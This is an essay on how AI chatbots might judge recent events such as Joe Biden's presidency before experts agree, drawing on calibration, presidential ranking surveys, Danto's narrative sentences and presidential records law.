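# How AI should judge recent events before expert consensus has formed

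## What a model is being asked when it is asked to judge a recent event

People ask AI chatbots to judge leaders, policies and wars that scholars have not yet agreed on. A typical case is a user asking in December 2026, "Was Joe Biden a good president?" Biden left office in January 2025, and historians have only begun to study his presidency. The chatbot has to reply within seconds, while historians may take decades to agree, and later scholars may reverse their verdict.

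Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that learn to predict what comes next in text by training on very large collections of it. Developers then train them further to answer questions. Such a model can write a fluent paragraph about Biden with whatever slant its developers want, or with none. How it should answer depends first on what the question involves, and the Biden question involves much more than it seems to.

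### Four kinds of claim

A verdict is an overall judgement of a leader or event. Any verdict on Biden rests on four kinds of claims: what happened, what caused what, how significant it was, and whether it was good. His economic programme provides an example of each.

The first question is what happened. Biden signed the American Rescue Plan, a pandemic relief law, on 11 March 2021, and it authorized about $1.9 trillion of federal spending, according to the Chicago Fed's *Some Inflation Scenarios for the American Rescue Plan Act of 2021* (2021). Anyone could confirm the signature that day. Annual US inflation reached 4.8% in 2021 and peaked at 9.1% in June 2022, according to *Post-COVID Inflation & the Monetary Policy Dilemma* (2023). The government publishes each month's figure about two weeks after the month ends, so each figure was soon known, but nobody could call June the peak until later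 months came in lower.

Some factual claims take longer to settle. Millions of people watched Biden's disastrous debate against Donald Trump in June 2024, but his condition in the months before it is harder to establish. In a memoir published in November 2026, Biden insists that he was able to do the job (Barrow, *Joe Biden's White House memoir is an unapologetic defense of four years*, 2026).

A model might be asked whether the American Rescue Plan caused the inflation that followed it. *Is the American Rescue Plan Taking Us Back to the '60s?* (2021), by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, estimated that the plan would add about 0.3 percentage points a year to inflation through 2022. Five months later, the same bank published *Why Is U.S. Inflation Higher than in Other Countries?* (Liu and Rivera-Reyes, 2022), which compared the United States with rich countries that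 had given their citizens less support. It estimated that by the end of 2021, US inflation was about 3 percentage points higher than it would have been with similarly modest support.

The two estimates conflict less than they appear to, because the 0.3-point figure covers only the American Rescue Plan, while the 3-point figure covers all pandemic support, including a large package that Trump signed in March 2020. A critic who attributes all 3 points to Biden has therefore misread the estimate. Liu and Rivera-Reyes also considered their estimate quite uncertain because they had so few quarters of data.

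Chicago Booth Review's *How Much Did COVID Stimulus Checks Spur Inflation?* (2026) describes a study of car sales that compared areas where households received larger payments with areas where they received smaller ones. Car prices rose 25%, and the researchers attributed less than a fifth of that rise to the payments. The car market had its own supply problems, so the result cannot be applied directly to rents or groceries. The question is hard to settle because a causal claim compares what happened with what would have happened if Congress had passed a smaller bill or none. Nobody can observe that alternative, so more data can only narrow the range of plausible answers.

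The significance of a recent event depends on events that have not happened yet. Julian Zelizer, a Princeton historian who has edited early scholarly assessments of every president since George W. Bush, cites Jimmy Carter, a one-term president who took up ideas, including environmental conservation, that later became central to politics. In Moment's *Opinion Interview with Julian E. Zelizer* (2026), he applied the same reasoning to Biden's programmes in green energy and semiconductor manufacturing, which Biden's successor is rapidly dismantling. Zelizer argued that they may still prove consequential because they showed a way for government to act in those fields. He may be right, but an observer in 2026 has no way to check.

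Even if the 3-point estimate is exactly right, it doesn't settle whether the spending was good. Liu and Rivera-Reyes add that without the spending, the economy might have tipped into deflation and slower growth, which would have been harder to manage. Somebody still has to decide whether the benefits justified the inflation, and a retired saver and a worker who kept a job may disagree without either being wrong about the facts. Noahpinion's *Was the American Rescue Plan a mistake?*, written by an economics commentator who had championed the plan, concludes that we will never really know whether it was a good idea.

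"Good" also needs a standard of comparison. *A year into Trump's term, voters say Biden was better* (Axios, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey in which 46% of US adults said Trump was doing a worse job than Biden and 40% said a better one. *Americans rank best recent presidents* (Mesa, 2026) reports a November poll that asked 2,000 adults to rank the four most recent presidents. Only 5% put Biden first, and 34% put him last. These results are compatible because a person can prefer Biden to Trump and still prefer Barack Obama to both.

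A reply such as "inflation hit 9.1%, therefore he was a bad president" skips three steps, each less certain than the inflation figure. A model makes the opposite mistake if it answers every part of the question with "it is too early to say", because the inflation figure has been public since July 2022.

### What expert consensus is, and how long it takes

Expert consensus means broad, stable agreement among people qualified to judge a question, reached after they have examined the evidence. Each part of that definition is necessary, and several things that resemble consensus lack at least one.

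Majority opinion, unlike expert consensus, doesn't require qualifications or a careful examination of the evidence. In YouGov's *Legacies of Presidents & First Ladies* (2026), a February survey of 2,255 US adult citizens, 7% rated Biden outstanding, 16% above average, 23% average, 12% below average and 38% poor. These ratings are good evidence of what Americans think of him but much weaker evidence about his presidency, because party loyalty accounts for so much of them. In the November ranking, 70% of Trump voters who identify with his MAGA movement put Biden last, while 63% of progressive Democrats put him second. Public opinion also changes over time. Bush left office deeply unpopular, but Mesa cites a June 2026 poll in which 42% of Americans viewed him favorably and 33% unfavorably. Gallup suggests that Biden's poor initial rating may also improve.

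Official findings usually come from people who have seen documents and questioned witnesses, which most commentators have not done. But the body that issues them may have a stake in the answer. The Biden White House's April 2023 review of the 2021 withdrawal from Afghanistan put much of the blame on conditions Trump had left behind. A September 2024 report by the Republican majority on the House Foreign Affairs Committee blamed Biden's administration. Zelizer's early judgement, in the Moment interview, partly agrees with each side. He held that the Trump administration set the terms and that the exit was badly handled.

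Agreement in the media can form within days. Reviewers at *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Atlantic* and *The New Yorker*, whose politics differ, largely made the same complaint about Biden's memoir, that he defends his record and hardly reflects on it. Shoaib (2026) collected their remarks in *Joe Biden's book called out over lack of accountability*. The reviewers had read the book and were competent to judge it, but their agreement settles very little about the presidency, since a president can govern well and write a self-serving memoir.

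Agreement among AI models can also be mistaken for expert consensus. A user who asks three chatbots about Biden and gets three similar answers may take the match for confirmation. In *Cultural Biases of Large Language Models and Humans in Historical Interpretation*, Celli and Spathoulas (2025) gave three models, all now old, and three students without historical training the same short descriptions of past decades, and asked them to assign each decade to a phase such as growth or crisis. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, on which 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. With five phases to choose from, the models scored 0.330 and the students 0.091. With three phases, the models scored 0.228 and the students 0.253. More tellingly, all three students labelled China's 1960s a crisis, which Celli and Spathoulas counted as a cultural bias because the theory behind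 the labels treats those years as growth. That theory may well be wrong, but by the study's own standard the students agreed on an incorrect answer. Agreement among models is also weak confirmation because models that learn from much the same text do not judge independently.

Consensus lag is the time between an event and a stable expert verdict on it. The lag varies with the kind of claim. Experts can confirm a signature within hours, but they may need years to agree on the causes of a period of inflation, and they may never agree on whether a trade-off was worth it. In *Biden's legacy*, historians told ABC News that a full assessment of his presidency would take years. Zelizer (2026), in *The Presidency of Joseph R. Biden*, gathered leading scholars for what the publisher's summary calls "a first draft of history". According to that summary, some observers hailed Biden's domestic legislation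 as the most momentous since the 1960s, yet by late 2024 his legacy was "in tatters". Scholars also rank him in surveys of presidents, but his place in one survey is not yet a stable verdict. A verdict can be recognized as stable only after a generation of new work has failed to change it.

### Credence and calibration

When there is no expert consensus to report, a person or a model can still give a credence, which is how probable they take a claim to be, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Calibration is how closely these credences match how often the claims turn out true. For example, a judge who gives ten claims a credence of 0.8 each is well calibrated if eight prove true and overconfident if only five do.

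But ten claims are too few to prove much. Even if the claims to which a judge assigns a probability of 0.8 come true only 60% of the time, eight or more out of ten will come true about one time in six.

The usual way to score probabilities is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. For each claim, take the stated probability *p*, subtract the outcome *o* (1 if the claim proved true, 0 if false), and square the result. The score is the average over all the claims, and lower is better. In the example:

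- each of the eight true claims adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, or 0.32 in all;
- each of the two false claims adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, or 1.28 in all;
- the Brier score is (0.32 + 1.28) / 10 = 0.16.

Someone who said 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25, and someone who declared all ten claims certain would have scored 0.20. The judge at 0.8 beats both, but a better informed judge who gave 0.9 to the eight true claims and 0.3 to the two false ones would have scored 0.026. Calibration is therefore only part of good judgement, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster can still know very little about which claims are true.

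A Brier score can be computed only for a claim with a known outcome, *o*. "US inflation will be below 4% in December 2023" can be scored because we know that it was. No outcome had settled whether "Biden was a good president" by 2026, and probably none ever will, so a model that gives that claim a probability of 0.6 can't be scored on it. Causal claims fall in between, since better studies may change opinion a great deal without producing a final outcome to score against.

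The substitutes for scoring a verdict directly are not fully satisfying. We can replace the verdict with a prediction that will resolve, such as "most historians surveyed in 2046 will place Biden in the top half of presidents". But that tests skill at forecasting historians, who may be wrong, and the result takes twenty years to arrive. We can also score a model on the claims that do resolve and trust it on the rest. This is more practical, but it assumes that a model with sound credences about inflation will also have sound credences about how to weigh the war in Gaza against new semiconductor plants, and the Brier score doesn't support that assumption.

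### How a model learns of recent events

A model gets most of its information from its training data, which contain little or nothing from after a date called the training cutoff. The cutoff is less sharp than the word suggests, because people go on writing about an event for decades. A model trained soon after an event has only the earliest coverage of it, even if the event falls well before the cutoff.

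Retrieval, which is a model's use of search or supplied documents to get information its training did not contain, fills part of the gap. The training data of a model with a January 2026 cutoff would not include that year's polls on Biden, his memoir, or Zelizer's interview about the scholars' volume, but the model could find them all in moments with a search tool.

The coverage a model would find is still early. There is plenty of it in Biden's case, because journalists and campaigners wrote about him constantly for years, but much of it is repetitive. Barrow's article on the memoir is an Associated Press story, which many outlets can reprint, and Shoaib's is a digest of other people's reviews. A model that retrieves ten pages on the book may have the observations of only two or three readers, and if it counts pages, it will overestimate a claim's independent support.

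Scholars writing in a mature literature have used archives that were closed to the first writers, spent years finding fault with one another's explanations, and set the story in a longer frame. Zelizer told Moment that his contributors trace Biden's immigration policy back to the 1960s rather than starting in 2021, but he still called the volume "a first take". Some first takes last. Looking back at his Bush volume, Zelizer thought his own chapter on conservatives and presidential power had held up. Predicting which first takes will last is hard for a model, as it is for anyone else.

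### Four views of what to do meanwhile

Some people think a model should withhold its verdict on a recent event until the record is complete and experts agree (the waiting view). Others think it should follow the best expert opinion now available, even if that opinion is unsettled (the early-expert view). A third group thinks it should weigh the evidence itself and give a provisional verdict, stating how uncertain it is (the direct-evidence view). A fourth thinks it should set out the serious positions and leave the verdict to the user (the range-of-views view).

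Holders of all four views can agree that Biden signed the American Rescue Plan and that inflation peaked at 9.1%. Their disagreement about the rest of the question depends on a few points that evidence or argument could help settle. The first is whether silence and balance are neutral. Suspended judgement (considering a question and deliberately holding no belief either way) and false balance (giving two sides equal weight when the evidence for them is unequal) may also push users in some direction. Two more empirical points are how well early human judgements have held up and how well current models judge fresh events. The last is whether a system that answers millions of people should be more reserved than a columnist or a history professor.

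## How scholars' rankings of US presidents have changed

Historians and political scientists have ranked US presidents in surveys since 1948. Because they keep ranking the same presidents, we can see how their verdicts change and test the common claim that a fair verdict on a president takes decades.

### How the surveys work

Arthur Schlesinger Sr., a Harvard historian, ran the first survey ranking US presidents for *Life* magazine in 1948. He asked 55 experts, most of them historians, to judge each president's performance in office and place him in one of five groups, from "great" to "failure" (Byrne and Vaughn, *The Dynamics of Presidential Legacies*, 2016). Schlesinger repeated the survey with 75 historians in 1962. His son, Arthur Schlesinger Jr., ran a smaller version in 1996 with 32 respondents, two of whom were politicians. In August 2026 Trump posted what appears to be an altered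 copy of the 1948 chart, with himself alone in a new top tier (Mediaite's *Trump Posts Presidential Rankings Declaring Him ‘The Greatest’* compares the two).

Siena College has surveyed scholars seven times since 1982, in the second year of each new presidency. In 2022, 141 scholars rated 45 presidents from 1 to 5 in twenty categories, including integrity, luck, court appointments, foreign policy and handling of the economy, according to Siena College Research Institute's *American Presidents* (2022). All the categories have equal weight.

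That choice helps some presidents, such as Richard Nixon. He came 28th overall in 2022, but 36th in the one category out of twenty that asks for the scholar's present overall view. He scores respectably on foreign policy, intelligence and willingness to take risks, and the Watergate scandal hurts him mainly in two categories, integrity and avoiding crucial mistakes. Byrne and Vaughn found that he averaged 25th in Siena's surveys and 32nd across the polls they reviewed.

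The broadcaster C-SPAN surveyed historians and other observers of the presidency in 2000, 2009, 2017 and 2021, and postponed its 2025 survey. Respondents score each president from 1 to 10 on ten qualities, such as crisis leadership and moral authority, and decide for themselves what each quality means. C-SPAN's *Total Scores/Overall Rankings* (2021) reports scores from 142 respondents, up from 91 in 2017.

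The simplest surveys are the Presidential Greatness surveys of 2015, 2018 and 2024, in which two political scientists, Brandon Rottinghaus and Justin Vaughn, asked specialists on the presidency to rate each president's overall greatness from 0 to 100. For the 2015 survey they invited 391 members of a section of the American Political Science Association, and 162 gave complete answers. For the 2024 survey they received 154 usable replies from 525 invitations, a response rate of 29.3% (Rottinghaus and Vaughn 2024, *Official Results of the 2024 Presidential Greatness Project Expert Survey*).

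Published figures for this last series don't always match. The University of Houston, where Rottinghaus teaches, announced 191 completed surveys in 2024 and lists Ulysses Grant's 2015 rank as 28th, while the official results imply 26th. Neither discrepancy changes the trends described below.

### Who has moved, and how far

The lists grew from 29 names in 1948 to 45 in 2024, which makes raw ranks misleading, so the table adds two measures. A president's percentile is the percentage of the other presidents on the list who ranked below him, so first place is 100 and last place is 0. The final column gives each president's rank in the later survey after removing everyone who was not on the earlier list.

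| President | Earlier rank | Later rank | Percentile | Later rank among the earlier names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | 28th of 29 (1948) | 17th of 45 (2024) | 4 to 64 | 9th of 29 |
| Eisenhower | tied 21st of 31 (1962) | 5th of 44 (2021) | 32 to 91 | 5th of 31 |
| Jackson | 6th of 29 (1948) | 21st of 45 (2024) | 82 to 55 | 12th of 29 |
| Wilson | 4th of 29 (1948) | 15th of 45 (2024) | 89 to 68 | 8th of 29 |
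| Andrew Johnson | 19th of 29 (1948) | 43rd of 45 (2024) | 36 to 5 | 28th of 29 |
| Lincoln | 1st of 29 (1948) | 1st of 45 (2024) | 100 to 100 | 1st of 29 |
| Buchanan | 26th of 29 (1948) | 44th of 45 (2024) | 11 to 2 | 29th of 29 |
| Truman | tied 8th of 31 (1962) | 6th of 45 (2024) | 75 to 89 | 6th of 31 |

Andrew Jackson fell 15 places between 1948 and 2024, but nine of those were because presidents who were not on the 1948 list ranked above him. Woodrow Wilson fell 11 places, seven of them for the same reason. Grant's rise, however, is larger than the change in his raw rank. In 1948 only Warren Harding ranked below him, and by 2024 he had passed 19 of the 28 others on that list.

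Dwight Eisenhower's 1962 rank is a tie, which some accounts list as 21st and others as 22nd. His rise also looks a little steeper because his later rank comes from C-SPAN, the survey that ranks him highest. Siena ranked him 6th in 2022 and the Presidential Greatness survey ranked him 8th in 2024, both far above his 1962 rank.

Other reputations have hardly moved. Abraham Lincoln has come first in every Schlesinger, C-SPAN and Presidential Greatness survey, and second or third in every Siena one. His predecessor, James Buchanan, has always been close to the bottom. Harry Truman's reputation among scholars has also been stable, although Byrne and Vaughn note that his public approval rating was 32% shortly before he left office in January 1953. Nine years later historians put him in the top ten, a judgment that has lasted for sixty years. He has always ranked between 7th and 9th in Siena's seven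 surveys.

### Why reputations change

Eisenhower had been out of office for less than two years when the 1962 respondents judged him. Many people then saw him as a genial figurehead who left the work to his staff. In the 1970s archivists opened his private papers, and scholars such as the political scientist Fred Greenstein concluded from them that he had directed policy closely but preferred to let others take the public role.

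The category scores fit this explanation fairly well. Siena College Research Institute's *2022 Survey of U.S. Presidents* (2022) lists every rank since its first survey in 1982. Eisenhower rose from 13th in 1982 to 5th in 2022 for executive ability, while his rank for imagination was 20th in both years. But he was already 11th overall in the first survey. By then scholars had also watched Vietnam and Watergate, and a president who avoided disasters may have looked more impressive for that reason alone. The papers probably explain much of his rise, though nobody can say how much.

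Changes in scholars' values explain more of the movement in the rankings of nineteenth-century presidents. In 1948 many historians still regarded Reconstruction, the federal effort after the Civil War to secure rights for freed slaves, as a mistake. They ranked Andrew Johnson, who had obstructed it, as an average president. Byrne and Vaughn attribute his later fall largely to the civil rights movement, which changed how scholars saw his record. Grant had enforced Reconstruction and sent troops against the Ku Klux Klan, so the same change should have helped his ranking.

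By 1982 Siena's scholars ranked Andrew Johnson 38th of 39 presidents, but they still ranked Ulysses Grant 36th. Grant began to climb only after 2000. He was 35th in Siena's 2002 survey, 26th in 2010 and 21st in 2022. History News Network credits a run of admiring biographies, by Jean Edward Smith (2001), Josiah Bunting (2004), H. W. Brands (2012), Ronald White (2016), and Ron Chernow and Charles Calhoun (both 2017). The dates only partly support this. C-SPAN's respondents moved Grant from 33rd to 23rd between 2000 and 2009, before four of the six books appeared, and he has gained only three places with them since. The later biographies may have followed the change of opinion as much as they caused it.

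Grant used to have a poor reputation largely because of the corruption of the men he appointed. Between 2002 and 2022, his rank for executive appointments in the Siena surveys rose only from 42nd to 38th, while his rank for domestic accomplishments rose from 35th to 17th. Scholars seem to still hold the corruption against him but give it less weight.

Jackson's fall follows a similar pattern in reverse. In the same twenty years he stayed 4th for willingness to take risks, but he dropped from 9th to 22nd for domestic accomplishments and from 22nd to 37th for integrity. The University of Houston attributes his decline mainly to growing attention to his treatment of Native Americans. Historians have always known that he drove Native Americans from their land, so the decline reflects how much more they now hold it against him, more than any new evidence.

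Changes in both knowledge and values have hurt Wilson's standing. In The Conversation's *Presidential greatness is rarely fixed in stone*, George Goethals, who studies leadership at the University of Richmond, points to Wilson's efforts to segregate federal offices and the military. Scholars have made these efforts more widely known, and readers now care more about them.

A president's rank can also change because of what his successors do. Biden ranked 14th when he first appeared in the survey, in 2024, and Rottinghaus suggested that following Trump had helped Biden, since scholars value stable political norms. Vaughn observed that in this survey, the first he and Rottinghaus had run since Trump left office, recent Democratic presidents moved up and recent Republicans other than Trump moved down. Trump ranked last, as he had in 2018.

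But the effect is hard to find in C-SPAN's 2021 survey, which also followed Trump's first term. Bill Clinton fell from 15th to 19th, George W. Bush rose from 33rd to 29th, and Ronald Reagan stayed 9th. A disliked successor can make an earlier president of the same party look better by contrast, or make the whole party look worse, and two surveys that point in different directions are too little evidence to choose between these explanations. C-SPAN had also added more than fifty respondents since 2017, so some of the changes may come from new people answering rather than from anyone changing their mind.

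### Who answers, and how they vote

The conservative media organization PragerU ran a survey in 2025 on the premise that earlier rankings came from "a narrow, left-leaning perspective". It approached 535 people and got 155 replies, almost exactly the same numbers as the 2024 Presidential Greatness survey. Its respondents ranked Biden last of 42 and Franklin Roosevelt 20th (The Washington Times, 2025).

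PragerU is right about the partisan balance of the academic panels. Republicans made up 16.5% of respondents to the 2015 Presidential Greatness survey. In the next survey they made up 13%, according to *More than politics* (2026), a blog post that compares that survey with PragerU's. For 2024, Rottinghaus and Vaughn list 95 Democrats, 15 Republicans and 44 independents or supporters of other parties, so about 10% were Republicans. Siena doesn't ask its scholars about their politics.

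How much scholars' politics affect the rankings depends on the president. In a large 1982 survey, 190 liberal historians and 50 conservative ones agreed on nine of the ten best presidents. Scholars disagree more about presidents they have lived under and perhaps voted for. A 2005 survey for *The Wall Street Journal* and the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, gave equal weight to Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning scholars. The Democratic-leaning scholars rated George W. Bush, then in office, the sixth-worst president, and the Republican-leaning ones rated him the sixth-best. His combined rank was 19th of 40, which was not close to either group's rating.

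The 2024 results show the same contrast between old and recent presidents, with a few exceptions:

| President | Republicans | Democrats | Independents and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lincoln | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
| Franklin Roosevelt | 3rd | 2nd | 3rd |
| Clinton | 10th | 12th | 11th |
| Jackson | 12th | 22nd | 22nd |
| Grant | 28th | 14th | 18th |
| Reagan | 5th | 18th | 14th |
| George W. Bush | 19th | 33rd | 31st |
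| Obama | 15th | 6th | 8th |
| Biden | 30th | 13th | 19th |
| Trump | 41st | 45th | 45th |

Scholars of both parties agree about Clinton, a recent president, but still disagree about Jackson and Grant, who died long ago. Republican scholars therefore seem to have accepted less of the recent revaluation than their colleagues. *Presidential Greatness in a Polarized Era* (Rottinghaus, Eady and Vaughn, 2020) used the 2018 survey and found that scholars' party and ideology affected their ratings of both past and present presidents, but only slightly.

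"Slightly" is fair for the list as a whole but too mild for Biden. If we weight the 2024 Republican and Democratic averages equally and leave out the independents, Biden drops from 14th to 19th and Reagan rises from 16th to 9th. These adjusted ranks are rough because the sample has so few Republicans. Equal weighting isn't obviously fairer either, since we have no particular reason to think that matching the parties' shares of the electorate makes a ranking more accurate. Still, Biden's rank could move five places through reweighting alone, even if every scholar's opinion stayed the same.

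Party doesn't explain all of the gap between PragerU's ranking and the academic ones. Republican scholars in 2024 ranked Biden 30th and Roosevelt 3rd, while PragerU's respondents ranked them last and 20th. PragerU also invited politicians and media figures, including Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. PragerU's *Presidential Rankings Survey* asked respondents to keep in mind principles that include adherence to the Constitution and national prosperity. Its respondents had also seen the end of Biden's term, which the scholars surveyed in 2024 had not.

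A change in criteria alone can alter the ranking of even the most highly regarded presidents. In 2026 Franklin's Opus, a nonprofit that works on history teaching, asked a panel to judge how well each president obeyed the Constitution, promoted liberty and led the country. The McConnell Center (2026) reported that the top five were Washington, Grover Cleveland, Calvin Coolidge, James Monroe and Reagan. Lincoln, who ranks first or close to first in every academic survey, was not in the top five.

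### Do verdicts take decades?

Siena's scholars have rated each president since Reagan in his second year, long before any archive opened, and again in every later survey, so we can compare his first rank with his latest. If early verdicts were worthless, the first rank would be a poor predictor of the latest.

| President | First rank, in his second year | First rank after leaving office | Rank in 2022 (of 45) | Shift, first to 2022 |
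|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reagan | 16th of 39 (1982) | 22nd (1990) | 18th | 2 |
| George H. W. Bush | 18th of 40 (1990) | 31st (1994) | 20th | 2 |
| Clinton | 16th of 41 (1994) | 18th (2002) | 14th | 2 |
| George W. Bush | 23rd of 42 (2002) | 39th (2010) | 35th | 12 |
| Obama | 15th of 43 (2010) | 17th (2018) | 11th | 4 |
| Trump | 42nd of 44 (2018) | 43rd (2022) | 43rd | 1 |

The shifts add up to 23 places, an average of just under four. Two ranks drawn at random from a list of 45 would differ by 15 on average, so the early ranks were much closer to the later ones than chance would predict. The shifts for Reagan and the elder Bush almost disappear once we allow for the longer list. Reagan, for example, ranked above 61% of the other presidents in both years.

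George W. Bush accounts for 12 of the 23 places, and without him the mean is 2.2. Siena's scholars first rated him in 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 but before the invasion of Iraq, Hurricane Katrina and the financial crisis. They ranked him 18th for foreign policy accomplishments that year and 42nd in 2010. Most of the evidence did not exist at the time of the first rating, so it would be odd to say the scholars misjudged it. His case shows the risk of rating an unfinished presidency, which is a different problem from waiting for archives.

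However, the results depend heavily on the starting point. The elder Bush ended up only two places from where he began, but he fell to 31st just after losing his bid for re-election and then recovered. If we start from the first survey after each president left office, all five presidents with a later rank to compare moved up, by an average of 5.8 places. Scholars may be harshest when a president has just left office, as the public was with George W. Bush, but five presidents are too few to establish a rule.

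Six cases are also too few to show how often an early rank goes badly wrong. One large shift in six is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a long-run rate anywhere from under 1% to about 64%. The periods between ratings are short too. Trump's two ratings are only four years apart, and even Reagan's span of forty years would have missed Grant's recovery, which began more than a century after he left office. The later rank is also only an opinion, so a small shift shows that scholars have been consistent, not that they are right.

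Scholars' verdicts on presidents do not always take decades to form. Their view of Truman formed within nine years and held, while their view of Eisenhower took about twenty years to settle. Since 1982, a president's approximate rank has usually been clear by his second year, unless something as large as the Iraq war came later.

That exception affects how to read Biden's own ranks. Siena's scholars put him 19th of 45 in 2022, just over a year into his term. They rated him highly for his ability to compromise (9th) and his court appointments (10th), and poorly for luck (34th) and his relationship with Congress (31st). The Presidential Greatness respondents who put him 14th answered between 15 November and 31 December 2023, and 36 of them listed him among the presidents hardest to assess. Both surveys came before the June 2024 debate, his withdrawal from the race and Trump's return to power.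 Scholars in the second survey ranked him second among the four presidents since 2001, behind Obama. In the November 2026 public poll, he was the president the fewest people put first, but those respondents, unlike the scholars, knew how his presidency had ended.

### What agreement between surveys is worth

The Siena, C-SPAN and Presidential Greatness surveys mostly agree with one another, but they are not independent enough to count as separate confirmations. C-SPAN invites its past participants back each time, and scholars in all three surveys read the same books and can look up earlier rankings before they answer.

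They may also share a standard set by Franklin Roosevelt. Five of the top ten presidents in C-SPAN's 2017 survey served between 1933 and 1969. In the World Economic Forum's *The best US presidents, according to presidential historians* (2017), Richard Norton Smith, a biographer who advises C-SPAN on the survey, took this as a sign that Roosevelt had "established the criteria by which we judge our leaders". If so, that would help explain why Roosevelt ranks high and why presidents who expanded the office rank above those who left it alone. *Ranking Presidents Is a Game, Not a Science* (Head, 2022) rejects the idea that Siena's scores make the exercise rigorous. That seems right about the precision of the ranks, but arbitrary rankings would probably not have kept Lincoln and Buchanan at opposite ends for more than seventy years.

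Agreement across the political divide is better evidence because party loyalty can't explain it, though both sides can still be wrong. In the 1982 survey that separated liberal historians from conservative ones, the liberals ranked Grant 34th of 36 presidents and the conservatives ranked him 35th. He had been dead for almost a century by then, and every major survey since 1948 had ranked him about as low.

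## The case for waiting

The case for waiting is that people can know little about a presidency soon after it ends. The presidency's importance depends partly on events that have not happened yet. The papers that would show how the president made decisions are still closed, and most people judging him have a stake in the answer. On this view, anyone who gives an overall verdict now is claiming knowledge that nobody has, so a chatbot should not give one.

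### Later events and significance

The philosopher Arthur Danto gave the best-known argument for the first premise in a 1962 paper, "Narrative Sentences". He imagined an Ideal Chronicler, who knows of every event as it happens and immediately records it accurately. In May 1618 the Chronicler could record that Protestant nobles in Prague had thrown two of the emperor's governors out of a window. But the Chronicler could not write that the Thirty Years War had begun, because nobody knew the fighting would last thirty years. The Chronicler also could not record Isaac Newton's birth as the birth of a great scientist. Danto used the term "narrative sentence" for a sentence that describes an event by referring to later ones.

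Biden's presidency already has its own narrative sentence, which is that he served between Trump's two terms. Any future history will probably say so on its first page, but the scholars who ranked him 14th in late 2023 could not have written it because Trump had not yet won the 2024 election.

*What did Danto show?*, a recent philosophy paper, explains how this differs from ordinary ignorance. Gathering more facts about the present normally improves the chance of explaining an event, but it doesn't help in Danto's cases because the fact that matters does not exist yet. On his view of time, a person who announced in 1618 that a thirty-year war had begun would have said something neither true nor false.

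The paper adds that hindsight can supply missing concepts. In 1831 Charles Darwin spent hours searching a Welsh valley for fossils and overlooked the scored rocks and stranded boulders that a glacier had left all around him. Historians in 2060 may likewise describe the Biden years with ideas that nobody has today.

The paper nevertheless concludes that Danto's point matters little in practice, since everyone already knows that some explanations must wait, and people usually develop new concepts by pursuing the inquiries they already have. That seems right about research, but a user who asks whether Biden was a good president may want the kind of claim that Danto's argument covers.

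A bigger problem for the waiting view is that Danto's argument applies just as well after the wait. A historian in 2046 won't know what happens in 2076. Danto accepted this and wrote in 1965 that we can never place an event in all the right stories, because we are "temporally provincial" about the future. His argument supports waiting only if most of a presidency's important effects appear within a few decades, which is plausible for inflation but much less so for climate policy.

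### When the records open

We can put dates on the second premise for Biden's papers. The Presidential Records Act of 1978 makes the official records of a president and his staff public property, starting with Ronald Reagan's. The Biden Library's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives 20 January 2030 as the date people can start requesting Biden's records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the general law on access to federal records. The library may open some earlier.

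A president may also restrict access to certain kinds of information for up to 12 years after leaving office, according to the National Archives' *The Presidential Records Act*. The six categories include classified national security information and confidential advice, according to American Oversight's *Records from Trump's First Term Are Eligible for Public Release*. For Biden, the 12 years end in January 2037.

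What happens then depends on the category. According to the National Archives' *Presidential Records*, four of the six categories match FOIA exemptions that can keep records closed for longer. The restriction on confidential advice matches none. In 2037, historians can therefore hope to read much of what aides told Biden about inflation, Afghanistan and running again, unless someone successfully claims a constitutional privilege. Classified papers may take longer. Barack Obama's 2009 Executive Order 13526 set a default of 25 years for historically valuable records, with exceptions that can run to 50 years or more. By that default, a secret memo about the August 2021 withdrawal from Kabul would open at the end of 2046.

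Even these dates are uncertain. In spring 2026 the Justice Department declared the Presidential Records Act unconstitutional. The main professional body for US historians sued, and the American Historical Association's *AHA Files Lawsuit to Defend the Presidential Records Act* warns that the department's memo could block access to hundreds of millions of records. In May a federal judge ordered Trump administration officials to follow the Act while the case continues, as CREW's *Judge rules Trump White House must comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026) reports. (CREW, a watchdog group, had asked for the order.)

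The administration maintains that papers created in the White House belong to Trump, according to NPR's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026). In October, appeals court judges pressed the administration's lawyer hard on where a president's authority over those papers would end, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*. The case may go to the Supreme Court.

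The lawsuit also points to a flaw in any simple rule of waiting for the records, because a president can delay the verdict on himself by keeping his papers closed. A sensible version of the waiting view would need an exception for that.

Opening Eisenhower's papers probably changed the verdict on him, but the historian Bret Devereaux gives a reason to expect fewer surprises about recent presidents. In ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, June 23, 2023 (On Historical Judgement)* (2023), he argues that people who believe George W. Bush had a secret motive for invading Iraq must explain why two later Democratic administrations, both hostile to the war, never released the proof. Biden's successor is hostile to him too, so the same reasoning makes a spectacular hidden scandal somewhat less likely. It doesn't apply to papers that would make Biden look better, because his successor has no reason to release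 them quickly.

### Judges with a stake

In a passage quoted in The New York Review of Books, Thucydides complained in the fifth century BC that eyewitnesses to the same event contradicted one another because they were partial or remembered poorly. The gap between Republican and Democratic scholars' rankings of Biden suggests that scholars are partial too.

Arthur Schlesinger Jr., who ran the 1996 presidential survey, is a good example because he was also a leading defender of writing history early. He worked in John F. Kennedy's White House, then wrote *A Thousand Days*, a history of the administration, in 14 months. Time magazine reported in December 1965 that critics accused him of "historical irresponsibility". It also reported that Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, thought Schlesinger a gossip and avoided saying anything important in front of him. Schlesinger's closeness to Kennedy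 gave him a stake in how the story was told and kept him from hearing some of the evidence.

Waiting only partly solves this problem. Devereaux gives the example of Johann Gustav Droysen and William Tarn, historians who lived under the Prussian and British monarchies and greatly admired Alexander the Great's empire. Alexander had been dead for more than 2,000 years, but their politics still influenced their judgment of him. Devereaux thinks historians should judge anyway and state the standards they use.

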